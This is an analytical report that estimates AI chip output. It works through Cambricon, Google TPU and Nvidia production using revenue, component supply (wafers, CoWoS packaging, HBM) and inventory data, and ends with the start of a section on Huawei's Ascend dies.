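The calculation assumes that the average price of an edge chip didn't change between 2024 and 2025. It could have changed if, say, Cambricon sold a different mix of products. But the result isn't very sensitive to it:

| Edge-chip price in 2025 | Edge chips | Siyuan 590s |
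|---|---|---|
| 118 yuan (a quarter of the 2024 price) | 28,800 | 88,600 |
| 235 yuan (half) | 14,400 | 103,000 |
| 471 yuan (unchanged) | 7,200 | 110,200 |
| 942 yuan (double) | 3,600 | 113,800 |

The edge price would have to fall by three-quarters to lower the count of AI chips by a fifth, and no increase in the edge price could raise the count above 117,436.

A bigger worry is that Cambricon's data-centre segment also sells complete servers. If the company counted each server as one unit, it sold more chips than the unit count shows. There probably weren't many such servers, because the segment's revenue averaged only about 59,000 yuan per unit, slightly below the reported market price of a single chip.

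The assumption that Cambricon sold 25,042 Siyuan 590s in 2024 has little effect on the 2025 count. If it sold 20,000 instead, the edge price drops to 345 yuan and the 2025 count falls by 2%, to about 107,600. Comparisons between the two years change much more, with growth in sales going from 4.4-fold to 5.4-fold. Epoch AI also calculates that the Siyuan 590's average price rose by 26%, from 46,560 to 58,760 yuan, and suggests that ByteDance got a discount in 2024 as the chip's first big customer. With 20,000 sold in 2024, the price would have risen by only about 3%, leaving little for a discount to explain. Outside estimates favour Epoch's sales figure, but the price rise is still much less certain than the 2025 count.

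Cambricon's published unit count provides a check on estimates made from revenue and price. Cambricon's *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026), its preliminary results for the year, put revenue at 6.50 billion yuan, up from 1.17 billion in 2024. About 6.48 billion of that came from the data-centre segment. Reports from September 2025 put the Siyuan 590's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the segment's revenue by that price gives an estimate of 81,000 to 108,000 chips. Even the top of that range is slightly below the 110,000 derived from the company's unit count, perhaps because the largest customers paid less than the market price.

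An analyst could instead have used the 2024 price. ByteDance reportedly bought 20,000 chips and is presumed to have accounted for 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue, which implies a price of about 46,500 yuan per chip. At that price, the 2025 revenue would represent about 139,000 chips, which is 26% too many.

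## Estimating Google's chips from Broadcom's sales

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so its spending on them is part of the AI revenue that Broadcom reports every quarter. An analyst can take that revenue, subtract what Broadcom earned from other products and customers, and divide the rest by the price of a TPU to estimate how many Google bought. The result matters because Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly due to its TPUs, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

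### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year and almost exactly $20 billion in the next, which ended on 2 November 2025. Broadcom (2025) attributes its AI growth to "custom AI accelerators and Ethernet AI switches". The accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, include Google's TPU. The switches are networking equipment, so their revenue has to be subtracted before using the total to estimate chip production.

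Epoch AI's *Methodology* does the subtraction for 2024, when Google and Meta were Broadcom's two main XPU customers:

- $12.2 billion × 65–70% = about $8–8.5 billion from XPUs
- minus Meta's $987 million = about $7–7.5 billion from Google

Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Some of that money may have gone on things other than XPUs. If none of it went on XPUs, the estimate of Google's spending would be about 14% higher.

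For 2025, Epoch AI estimates Google's share instead. If XPUs again made up 65% of AI revenue, they brought in $13 billion, and a 90% share of that for Google is about $12 billion. The bank HSBC put Google's share at 78% for 2026, when Broadcom would be supplying more customers, which suggests a share of at least 85% in 2025, or $11 billion. Epoch also tried scaling up the 2024 figure by the growth in Google's total capital spending, roughly 75%, which gives $12–13 billion. This is the weakest of the three methods because Google may have changed how it divides its spending between chips, buildings and networks, and the $13 billion figure would leave no XPU revenue from Meta. The estimates all fall within about $1 billion of $12 billion, and the price of a TPU is much more uncertain than that.

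### From production cost to price

TPUs had no public selling price in these years, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. Its bill of materials has four parts:

- the logic die: the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it
- the HBM: the number of gigabytes times the price per gigabyte
- CoWoS packaging
- power hardware, the circuit board, assembly and testing

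For the seventh-generation TPU (v7, or "Ironwood"), the total comes to $4,600–5,500. Memory is probably the largest item. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 192 gigabytes of HBM, which would cost about $2,900 at $15 a gigabyte, the middle of Epoch's general range. If memory rose to $20 a gigabyte and Broadcom kept the same margin, the TPU's price would rise by about 19%, and an analyst still using the old price would overestimate the number of chips by the same percentage.

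The cost excludes networking equipment, as it should, because the revenue figure excludes it too.

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of production. If the margin is 60%, the cost is the other 40% of the price, so:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Mistakenly adding 60% to the cost gives a price of $1,600, and dividing Broadcom's sales by that price gives a chip count 56% too high.

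Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50–65%. For the v7, the extremes are:

- $4,600 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = $9,200
- $5,500 ÷ (1 − 0.65) = $15,700

Epoch's Monte Carlo simulation narrows this to $9,800–14,700, with a median of $12,000. So $1 billion buys about 68,000 to 102,000 v7s, or 83,000 at the median price. Most of the uncertainty comes from the margin. Increasing the margin from 50% to 65% raises the price by 43%, while going from the lowest cost to the highest raises it by 20%.

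### The dispute over margin and price

Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on custom chips. In early 2024, Tan said the business could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom said custom chip margins were lower than that, and hinted that they were also below those of its semiconductor division, which were in the mid to high 60s. UBS estimated 55%. On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that the figure was 45–50%. He said yields and costs had improved and AI would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of the semiconductor business. Epoch AI takes this to mean 60–65%.

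Tan was talking to investors, who like high margins, but the semiconductor division's results provide a rough check on his claim. The division had revenue of $12.5 billion that quarter, including $8.4 billion from AI, according to Techzine's *Broadcom*, and its gross margin was 68%. If XPUs made up 65% of the AI revenue and had a gross margin of 45–50%, the rest of the division must have had a margin of 82–86%. If the XPU margin was 60%, the rest needed only 74%. Tan's claim therefore requires less extraordinary margins elsewhere in the division, though this check doesn't rule out a figure like UBS's 55%.

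Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000. The table assumes a production cost of $5,000, so that prices and margins can be compared directly:

| Evidence | Price of a v7 | Gross margin | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A semiconductor research firm | $8,000 | 38% | 125,000 |
| The suggestion Tan rejected | $9,100–10,000 | 45–50% | 100,000–110,000 |
| UBS | $11,100 | 55% | 90,000 |
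| The Information, a news site | $12,000 | 58% | 83,000 |
| Another analyst | $13,000 | 62% | 77,000 |
| Epoch AI's reading of Tan's reply | $12,500–14,300 | 60–65% | 70,000–80,000 |

The $8,000 estimate is an outlier. Across Epoch's range of costs, it would leave Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, below even the figure Tan rejected. But it's hard to dismiss, because the same firm's prices for three earlier TPUs ($3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e) are all close to Epoch's. One possible explanation is that the firm made its estimate before the design of the v7, formerly known as the v6p, was final.

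### The mix of versions

Google buys more than one version of the TPU at a time, and the prices differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI divides each quarter's spending by an average price, weighted by each version's share of the units. Combining its median prices with its conversion to H100-equivalents shows how much the version matters:

| Version | Median price | Chips per $1 billion | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
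|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Google says little about its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with people who know the TPU business. They say that production switches quickly from one version to the next, and that cheaper chips for inference are made at the same time as larger ones for training. Google's announcements are only a rough guide to production dates. Production of the v5e, for example, was well under way months before Google offered customers a preview in August 2023.

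From July to September 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 729,000 v6es and 51,000 v7s, which would have cost about $3.6 billion. With the same spending and different shares, the count changes a lot:

| v7 share of units | Total TPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 878,000 | 814,000 |
| 7% (Epoch AI's estimate) | 781,000 | 796,000 |
| 20% | 637,000 | 770,000 |
| 50% | 451,000 | 735,000 |

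Confusing the v6e with the v7 can nearly halve the estimated number of chips but hardly affects the estimated computing power. Confusing the v5e with the v6e distorts the computing total more, because a dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as much computing power as one spent on the v5e. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch revised its model so that Google switches to new versions sooner, and also lowered the top of its margin range from 70% to 65%. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their computing power by 36%.

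The revised estimates add up to about 2.19 million TPUs for 2024 and 2.35 million from January to 2 November 2025. Two-thirds of the 2024 chips were v5es, and 87% of the 2025 chips were v6es. So although the number of chips barely grew, their combined computing power tripled, from about 730,000 H100-equivalents to 2.17 million.

### What changed in 2026

Until the end of 2025, Epoch AI could treat every TPU as Google's, but that assumption no longer holds. On Broadcom's results call in September 2026, Tan said the company had delivered the v7 "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Anthropic placed orders worth $10 billion and $11 billion with Broadcom during 2025. Assigning all of Broadcom's TPU revenue to Google will now overstate the number of TPUs Google has, even if the total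 number of TPUs is right.

The total may not be right either, because Anthropic seems to pay much more per chip. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a summary of work by SemiAnalysis, says that Broadcom is selling Anthropic about 400,000 v7s for about $10 billion. That is $25,000 each, about twice Epoch AI's median price to Google of $12,000. The order probably includes other hardware, such as complete racks. Dividing $10 billion by $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than double the reported number.

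Estimates of Google's share must also subtract a growing number of other Broadcom customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a fifth XPU customer in December 2025, with an order for $1 billion, and Tan spoke of six in September 2026. The company expects about $58 billion of AI revenue in its 2026 financial year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. If about 73% of that comes from XPUs, an error of ten percentage points in a customer's share of XPU revenue amounts to $4.2 billion, or about 350,000 v7s at $12,000 each. Broadcom expects Anthropic to overtake Google as its largest customer in 2027.

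The 73% XPU share of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) and covers the quarter to 2 August 2026. Networking made up the other 27%, down from 30–35% in earlier years. AI revenue that quarter was $16.7 billion, so an analyst still assuming a 65% XPU share would have missed $1.3 billion of custom-chip revenue, equivalent to about 110,000 v7s. If networking instead grew to 40% of AI revenue, the same assumption would overstate XPU revenue by 8%.

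Finally, an estimate based on Broadcom's sales alone would miss any TPUs that other companies supply. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working on the TPU 8i and cheaper versions of the v7 and v8, and that Google is in talks with Marvell. This conflicts with Tan's statement that Broadcom has begun production shipments of the 8i for Google. Tan is the better source on what Broadcom ships, but MediaTek could be supplying other versions.

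### The latest volumes

Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000. That is well below the 781,000 it estimated for July to September 2025, which were mostly v6es. But if nearly all the 2026 chips were v7s, their total computing power was about 30% higher, so the lower count doesn't mean that Google was cutting back.

The estimate fits Broadcom's revenue reasonably well. XPUs would have made up $5.5–5.9 billion of the $8.4 billion in AI revenue for the quarter that ended around the start of February. If Google accounted for 78–90% of the XPU revenue, it spent $4.3–5.3 billion, or $9,700–12,000 for each of the 441,000 chips, which is about what one would expect for a mix dominated by the v7. At the research firm's price of $8,000, the same money would have bought 530,000 to 660,000 chips. The price dispute hardly affected the 2025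 total because the v7 was a small part of that year's mix, but the lower price could now push the count above Epoch's interval.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate of about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to check. Broadcom's XPU revenue in the quarter to 2 August was about $12.2 billion. If it all came from TPUs, that would be about $15,200 per TPU, which is above Epoch's price range for the v7. Sales to other XPU customers and Anthropic's higher price could explain the gap, and Epoch's quarter may not cover the same months as Broadcom's.

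Forecasts for all of 2026 are higher. The Next Web attributes to Google a projection of 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* says production forecasts for 2026 jumped from about 2 million to about 4 million, and puts 2027 at only 5 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the first and third quarters of 2026 total 1.24 million. To reach 4.3 million, Google's suppliers would have to ship over 1.5 million in each of the other two quarters, nearly twice Epoch's figure for the third. That looks unachievable unless the forecasts include many chips from MediaTek or Epoch's numbers are much too low.

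## Wafers, packaging and memory as evidence of output

Unlike dividing revenue by price, counting physical inputs does not require the analyst to know what Nvidia charges for a chip. Every B200 needs two logic dies, a place on a packaging wafer and 192 gigabytes of HBM. The analyst does need to know manufacturing yields and the total supply of each input, and suppliers publish little about either.

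### What one chip uses up

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset that covers four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and three inputs: advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. With the number of dies per chip written out separately, the formulas behind it are:

logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

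HBM = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

CoWoS uses its own wafers, which carry interposers, thin silicon layers whose wiring connects the logic dies to the memory. Each interposer becomes one package. All three formulas include packaging yield because when a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too.

For the B200, Epoch AI gives two dies of about 800 mm² each, a die yield of 40–70% (most likely 60%), and a packaging yield of 65–95%. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a chip from a Supermicro server, confirms the two large dies and shows eight stacks of HBM. The interposer measures up to 2,831 mm², according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance*. If the outer 3 mm of each wafer is unusable, a logic wafer has room for about 62 dies and a CoWoS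 wafer for about 16 packages.

At a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of the range, a million B200s need:

- 2 million dies ÷ (62 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 67,000 logic wafers
- 1 million packages ÷ (16 × 0.8) = 78,000 CoWoS wafers
- 192 million gigabytes ÷ 0.8 = 240 million gigabytes of HBM, or $3.6 billion at $15 a gigabyte

Packaging yield has a large effect on all three:

| Needed for a million B200s | 65% packaging yield | 80% | 95% |
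|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 83,000 | 67,000 | 57,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 96,000 | 78,000 | 66,000 |
| HBM (million gigabytes) | 295 | 240 | 202 |

Packaging yield in 2025 was probably in the upper part of the range, because a mask change had fixed Blackwell's early packaging problems by late 2024. Die yield affects only the number of logic wafers needed. At 80% packaging yield, the million chips need 58,000 logic wafers if 70% of dies work and 101,000 if 40% do.

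### The scarcest input sets the limit

An analyst can run the same formulas backwards, from inputs to chips. Suppose Nvidia obtained 20,000 logic wafers, 20,000 CoWoS wafers and 50 million gigabytes of HBM in a quarter (invented numbers) and used them all for B200s:

- the logic wafers are enough for 298,000 chips
- the CoWoS wafers are enough for 256,000
- the HBM is enough for 208,000

Nvidia could have made at most 208,000 B200s. Packaging was not the limit, so another 10,000 CoWoS wafers wouldn't have raised output, and an analyst who looked only at packaging would have overestimated output by 23%. The leftover dies would have piled up unused.

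The limit also depends on which chip the designer makes. The B300 has two large dies and eight HBM stacks like the B200, but each stack has 12 layers of memory instead of 8, according to Lockwood's notes on the chip. That raises its memory to 288 gigabytes, so the same 50 million gigabytes would be enough for only 139,000 B300s.

Memory is therefore weak evidence of chip output when the analyst doesn't know the mix of chip models. Epoch AI counts 681,252 H100s and H200s combined for the last quarter of 2024. They would contain 54 million gigabytes of memory if they were all H100s and 96 million if they were all H200s. To estimate total HBM shipments, Epoch AI assumes that the H200's share rose along an S-shaped curve.

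### Estimating supply when the supplier is silent

TSMC doesn't disclose how many advanced wafers it makes, but it publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3 nm process, the most advanced then in wide use, brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated $20,000 per wafer to get 400,000 wafers, with a range of 364,000 to 471,000 for prices between $22,000 and $17,000. It then divides the 400,000 by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%, to get a global total of 445,000.

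The 5 nm figures include the B200's process, which TSMC markets as 4 nm. The 3 nm and 5 nm estimates for the four quarters of 2025 total about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide.

For CoWoS there is no revenue figure to start from. Analysts publish estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year, and Epoch draws a straight line between them:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
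|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

At the midpoint of each range, capacity grew from 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, or by about 2,700 each month. The twelve months total 661,000 wafers. The low ends of the ranges give 615,000 and the high ends 708,000.

The straight line is a guess, since TSMC may have added capacity in bursts. If capacity had stayed at 37,500 through June and then jumped to 70,000, the annual total would have been 645,000, only 2% lower. But the first-half total would have been 225,000 instead of 282,000, or 20% lower. This is one reason to trust Epoch's annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

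Memory makers disclose more, though not consistently. Epoch estimates the size of the HBM market with this formula:

global HBM revenue = one maker's HBM revenue ÷ its market share

SK Hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its revenue from DRAM (the broader class of memory that includes HBM) in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. Dividing a company's HBM revenue by its market share gives total HBM revenue across all suppliers, but the market shares are also estimates, made by Counterpoint Research. If Micron had 21% of the market, $2 billion implies a total of $9.5 billion, but if it had 18%, the total was $11.1 billion. An error of three percentage points would matter much less for a company with a larger share, such as SK Hynix, but its HBM revenue is estimated from a rounded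 percentage.

Epoch's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion, but Epoch used those totals to constrain its quarterly figures, so the two should match closely. Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion for 2025 is better support for Epoch's 2025 total.

### How much of the supply AI chips used

To find each designer's share, Epoch AI converts its estimates of chips sold into inputs, adds inputs in unsold stock, and divides by supply. It estimates these shares for 2025:

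| Input | Four designers together | Nvidia alone |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 69% |
| CoWoS | about 87% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | 7% |

The shares limit how many chips could have been made, but they aren't an independent count because the calculation starts from chip sales. If the four designers had made 15% more chips than Epoch estimates, with the same mix, they would have needed all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. About 11% more would have required all the HBM supply. Uncertainty about supply and yields makes both limits imprecise, but they are tight enough to rule out, say, a doubling of Epoch's chip count.

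The supply of advanced logic wafers does not usefully limit estimates of AI chip output, because the four designers could have made nearly ten times as many chips before running out. Most of these wafers are used for phones, PCs and networking equipment, and Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four designers combined.

Shared supply is also poor evidence because the analyst has to subtract other uses to estimate AI use. Suppose other uses take 13% of CoWoS and an analyst puts them at 15%. The estimate of AI use falls from 87% to 85%, an error of about 2%. If other uses take 90% of logic wafers and the analyst puts them at 92%, the estimate of AI use falls from 10% to 8%, an error of 20%. A modest change in phone orders could have the same effect.

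Packaging gives the tightest limit on output in early 2025, and memory gives it later that year. Epoch estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose to 97% by the end of 2025. There may still have been a packaging shortage when the CoWoS share was about 85%, because Blackwell chips need a newer version of the process, CoWoS-L. Industry reports described stocks building up on the older version in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

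Logic wafers limited AI chip production less than CoWoS packaging or HBM in these years because AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for wafers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Expanding the supply of CoWoS or HBM mostly required new factory capacity.

The four designers' use does not account for about 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth $2.65 billion. This remainder went to other buyers or into stocks, or reflects errors in the model. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, just before American export controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12–15 a gigabyte, those stacks were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, at least half of the remainder. The remainder fell to 15% in the following quarter. Chinese stockpiling fits both the large remainder and its later fall better than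 random error does, and it matters for how many chips Huawei can make.

### When analysts agree

SemiAnalysis published its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments for 2025, which Epoch AI compares with its figures. The last column here gives the wafer price at which Epoch's method would have produced SemiAnalysis's number:

| 2025 | Epoch AI (wafers) | SemiAnalysis (wafers) | Difference | Matching price |
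|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second quarter | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third quarter | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth quarter | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch's figure is higher every time, which points to a systematic cause, such as an assumed wafer price that is too low. Epoch suggests that the average price varied with the mix of customers and 3 nm versions, while its model keeps the price fixed. Two of the prices that would make the figures match are slightly above the top of Epoch's range. Still, a gap of 4–13% is small compared with the uncertainty in most chip counts.

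How strongly this comparison supports the estimate depends on where SemiAnalysis got its numbers. It tests the whole method if SemiAnalysis had sources inside the supply chain, but only the wafer price if SemiAnalysis also started from TSMC's published revenue.

The same doubt applies to several of Epoch's other checks. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, supplied all four year-end figures in Epoch's estimate of CoWoS capacity. Epoch then cites SemiWiki's estimates of the shares of CoWoS used by AMD (8%) and Google (13%) to support its own estimates of 8.6% and 13%. Epoch also uses TrendForce, a market research firm, both as a source for CoWoS capacity and as a check on HBM shares. If SemiWiki's capacity figure were 10% too high, everyone who copied it would make the same error, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

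The bank JP Morgan provides a more useful comparison because it disagrees in places:

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

JP Morgan's figures in the Google rows are for Broadcom, so they may include chips for Meta and others. That probably explains only part of the 19,000-wafer gap. Meta accounted for about 12% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2024, and 12% of 70,000 wafers is 8,400. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't determine what explains the rest.

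### Lags between parts and sales

To allow for the delay between parts and sales, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, and that packaging and HBM use come about eight weeks before the sale. A quarter has 13 weeks, so ten-thirteenths of the logic wafers for one quarter's sales belong to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, Epoch rounds the fraction to two-thirds:

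packages made this quarter = ⅓ × chips sold this quarter + ⅔ × chips sold next quarter

Amazon's Trainium2 shows the effect of the lag between production and delivery. Epoch estimates that Amazon received 335,000 of these chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the following quarter. TSMC would therefore have packaged about 372,000 in the last quarter of 2025, 11% more than Amazon received, and produced logic wafers equivalent to 377,000 chips. Ignoring the lag would understate how much packaging capacity was in use.

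The lags are uncertain. Epoch AI's methodology for the dataset gives 10 weeks for logic, while its FAQ gives 12, though using 12 would raise the Trainium2 figure by only about 2%.

The choice of period made a larger difference. An earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis assumed a 16-week logic lag and compared 2025's chips with wafers made from September 2024 to August 2025. The four designers' share came out at about 12%, compared with 10% in the later version. Most of that gap probably comes from the dates. The earlier period had only 3.2–3.5 million wafers, against about 3.8 million in calendar 2025, and dividing the same number of AI wafers by the smaller total turns 10% into 11–12%.

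### Turning inventory into chips

Sales-based counts also miss chips that the designer has made but not sold. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 lists $21.4 billion of inventory:

| Category | Value | Likely contents for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | HBM and other purchased parts |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | Dies awaiting packaging, unfinished packages |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Complete chips awaiting sale |

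Accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing that value by the production cost per chip gives an estimate of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives that cost for the B200. Dividing by the selling price instead, around $37,000, would give a count nearly six times too low.

Nvidia also makes other products, and Epoch AI assumes that AI chips account for 70–80% of the inventory, in line with their share of revenue. At 75%, a rough conversion of the finished goods goes like this:

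- $8.8 billion × 75% = $6.6 billion of AI chips
- minus 700,000 older H200s at $3,480 each, or $2.4 billion, leaves $4.2 billion
- $4.2 billion ÷ $6,400 = about 650,000 B200s

The result would be about 990,000 if the $8.8 billion were all AI chips, and about 530,000 if the remaining chips were all B300s, whose extra memory raises the cost to roughly $7,800.

Work in process is harder to convert into a chip count because a pair of bare dies costs about $900 and a finished chip costs about seven times as much. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips have reached packaging, with a range of 55–82%. Valuing these at the full B200 cost and the rest at $900 gives an average of $4,750, so $6.6 billion of work in process represents about 1.4 million chips. The estimate would be 1.7 million if 55% had reached packaging and 1.2 million if 82% had. Epoch AI's earlier version assumed an even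 split, which would give 1.8 million.

The conversion is close to guesswork for AMD because Epoch thinks AI chips could make up 15% to 70% of the company's inventory. At those shares, the $2.5 billion of finished goods AMD held in March 2026 would include between $375 million and $1.75 billion of AI chips. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold their unfinished chips, so these don't appear on the two companies' balance sheets. Epoch leaves those stocks out and so probably underestimates what the two companies used.

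### The unsold H200s

The figure of 700,000 H200s comes from a Reuters report that Nvidia had about that many in stock at the end of 2025 and probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the American government allowed it. Nvidia hasn't published a count. Valued at production cost, that many chips would make up about 28% of Nvidia's finished goods inventory in January, so the figure is at least compatible with the balance sheet.

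A count based on 2025 revenue omits these H200s, while a count based on inputs includes them, along with the H20s that Nvidia wrote off earlier in the year. If Nvidia later sells the H200s, an analyst who adds those sales to an earlier production total will count the chips twice.

The production dates of these chips are uncertain. Epoch AI assigns 45% of them to the third quarter of 2025, reasoning that Nvidia wouldn't hold popular chips for long and that production was shifting to Blackwell by the end of the year. A different split could move hundreds of thousands of chips between quarters without changing the annual total.

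The stock also matters for export policy. Epoch AI notes that American rules on H200 licences require evidence that sales to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. The 700,000 chips contain about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for over 500,000 B200s before packaging losses. Because that memory has already been used, selling the chips in stock doesn't reduce the memory available to American buyers, but making more H200s to replace them would.

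### Packaging and memory in 2026

Estimates of CoWoS capacity have risen during 2026. Epoch AI's model puts TSMC's capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, while TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* gives TrendForce's figure as 120,000–140,000. Interpolating from the middle of the range for the end of 2025 gives 1.04 million wafers for the year with Epoch's figure and 1.23 million with TrendForce's, a difference of 19%. TrendForce also expects CoWoS supply to fall about 10% short of demand at the end of 2026, compared with 20% early in the year.

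UBS expects Nvidia to need 678,000 of these wafers in 2026, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. The investment bank KeyBanc forecasts 650,000, up 76% on 2025, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*. The article calls these "units", but they must be wafers, since Nvidia already sells several million chips a year. The growth rate implies about 369,000 wafers for 2025, close to Epoch's 377,000.

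At 16 packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 80–95%, the two forecasts imply 8.3–10.3 million chips in the year, or 4.2–5.2 million in an average half-year. As a rough comparison, Nvidia's computing revenue for the two quarters to October 2026 was probably $157–165 billion, equivalent to 3.2–4.3 million chips at B300 prices of $38,000–49,000. The two half-year ranges barely overlap. The wafer forecasts may be too high, Rubin may need larger packages than the B200, or Nvidia may have packaged many chips that it hadn't yet sold.

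Nvidia's inventory rose from $15.0 billion in July 2025 to $19.8 billion three months later, according to Boardroom Alpha. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it had reached $31.6 billion by July 2026, and that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Finished goods therefore fell from about $8.7 billion to $7.0 billion over the year, so the increase in total inventory was not a buildup of unsold chips.

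Memory remains the tighter limit. Rallies reports that KeyBanc cut its forecast for Rubin from 2 million chips to 1.5 million because of delays to HBM4, the new generation of memory that Rubin uses, although it expected Nvidia's packaging capacity to grow. Nvidia is buying far ahead to secure supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and that the company attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Memory accounted for $160 billion of the July figure, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

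These commitments are a poor guide to current output. Nvidia expects to take only $69 billion of the $390 billion by the end of January 2027, and most of the rest over the next two years. The total covers manufacturing capacity as well as parts, and buyers tend to over-order in a shortage, as the bullwhip effect predicts. Memory prices are also rising, so a larger commitment may not buy proportionately more gigabytes.

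Logic wafers may become better evidence of AI chip output than they were in 2025. Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a growing share of advanced wafers over the next few years. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026) reports that the founder said in March that the bottleneck might move back to chip fabrication. If AI chips used half of the world's 3 nm wafers, an error of two percentage points in other customers' share would change the estimate of AI use by only 4%.

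## Estimating Huawei's AI chip production

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes, and its main suppliers have reasons not to disclose this either. TSMC faces penalties over dies that ended up with Huawei. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that has replaced TSMC, depends on export-controlled equipment. Most of China's HBM came from Samsung, much of it in the weeks before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Analysts estimate how many dies and HBM stacks Huawei could obtain and how many chips those parts would make, because they can't calculate production by dividing revenue by price.

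The estimates for 2024 and 2025 cover two models, the 910B and the 910C. The 910B has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and the 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes. China stockpiled HBM mostly in 16-gigabyte stacks, so a 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight.

### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) presents SemiAnalysis's model, which starts with more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

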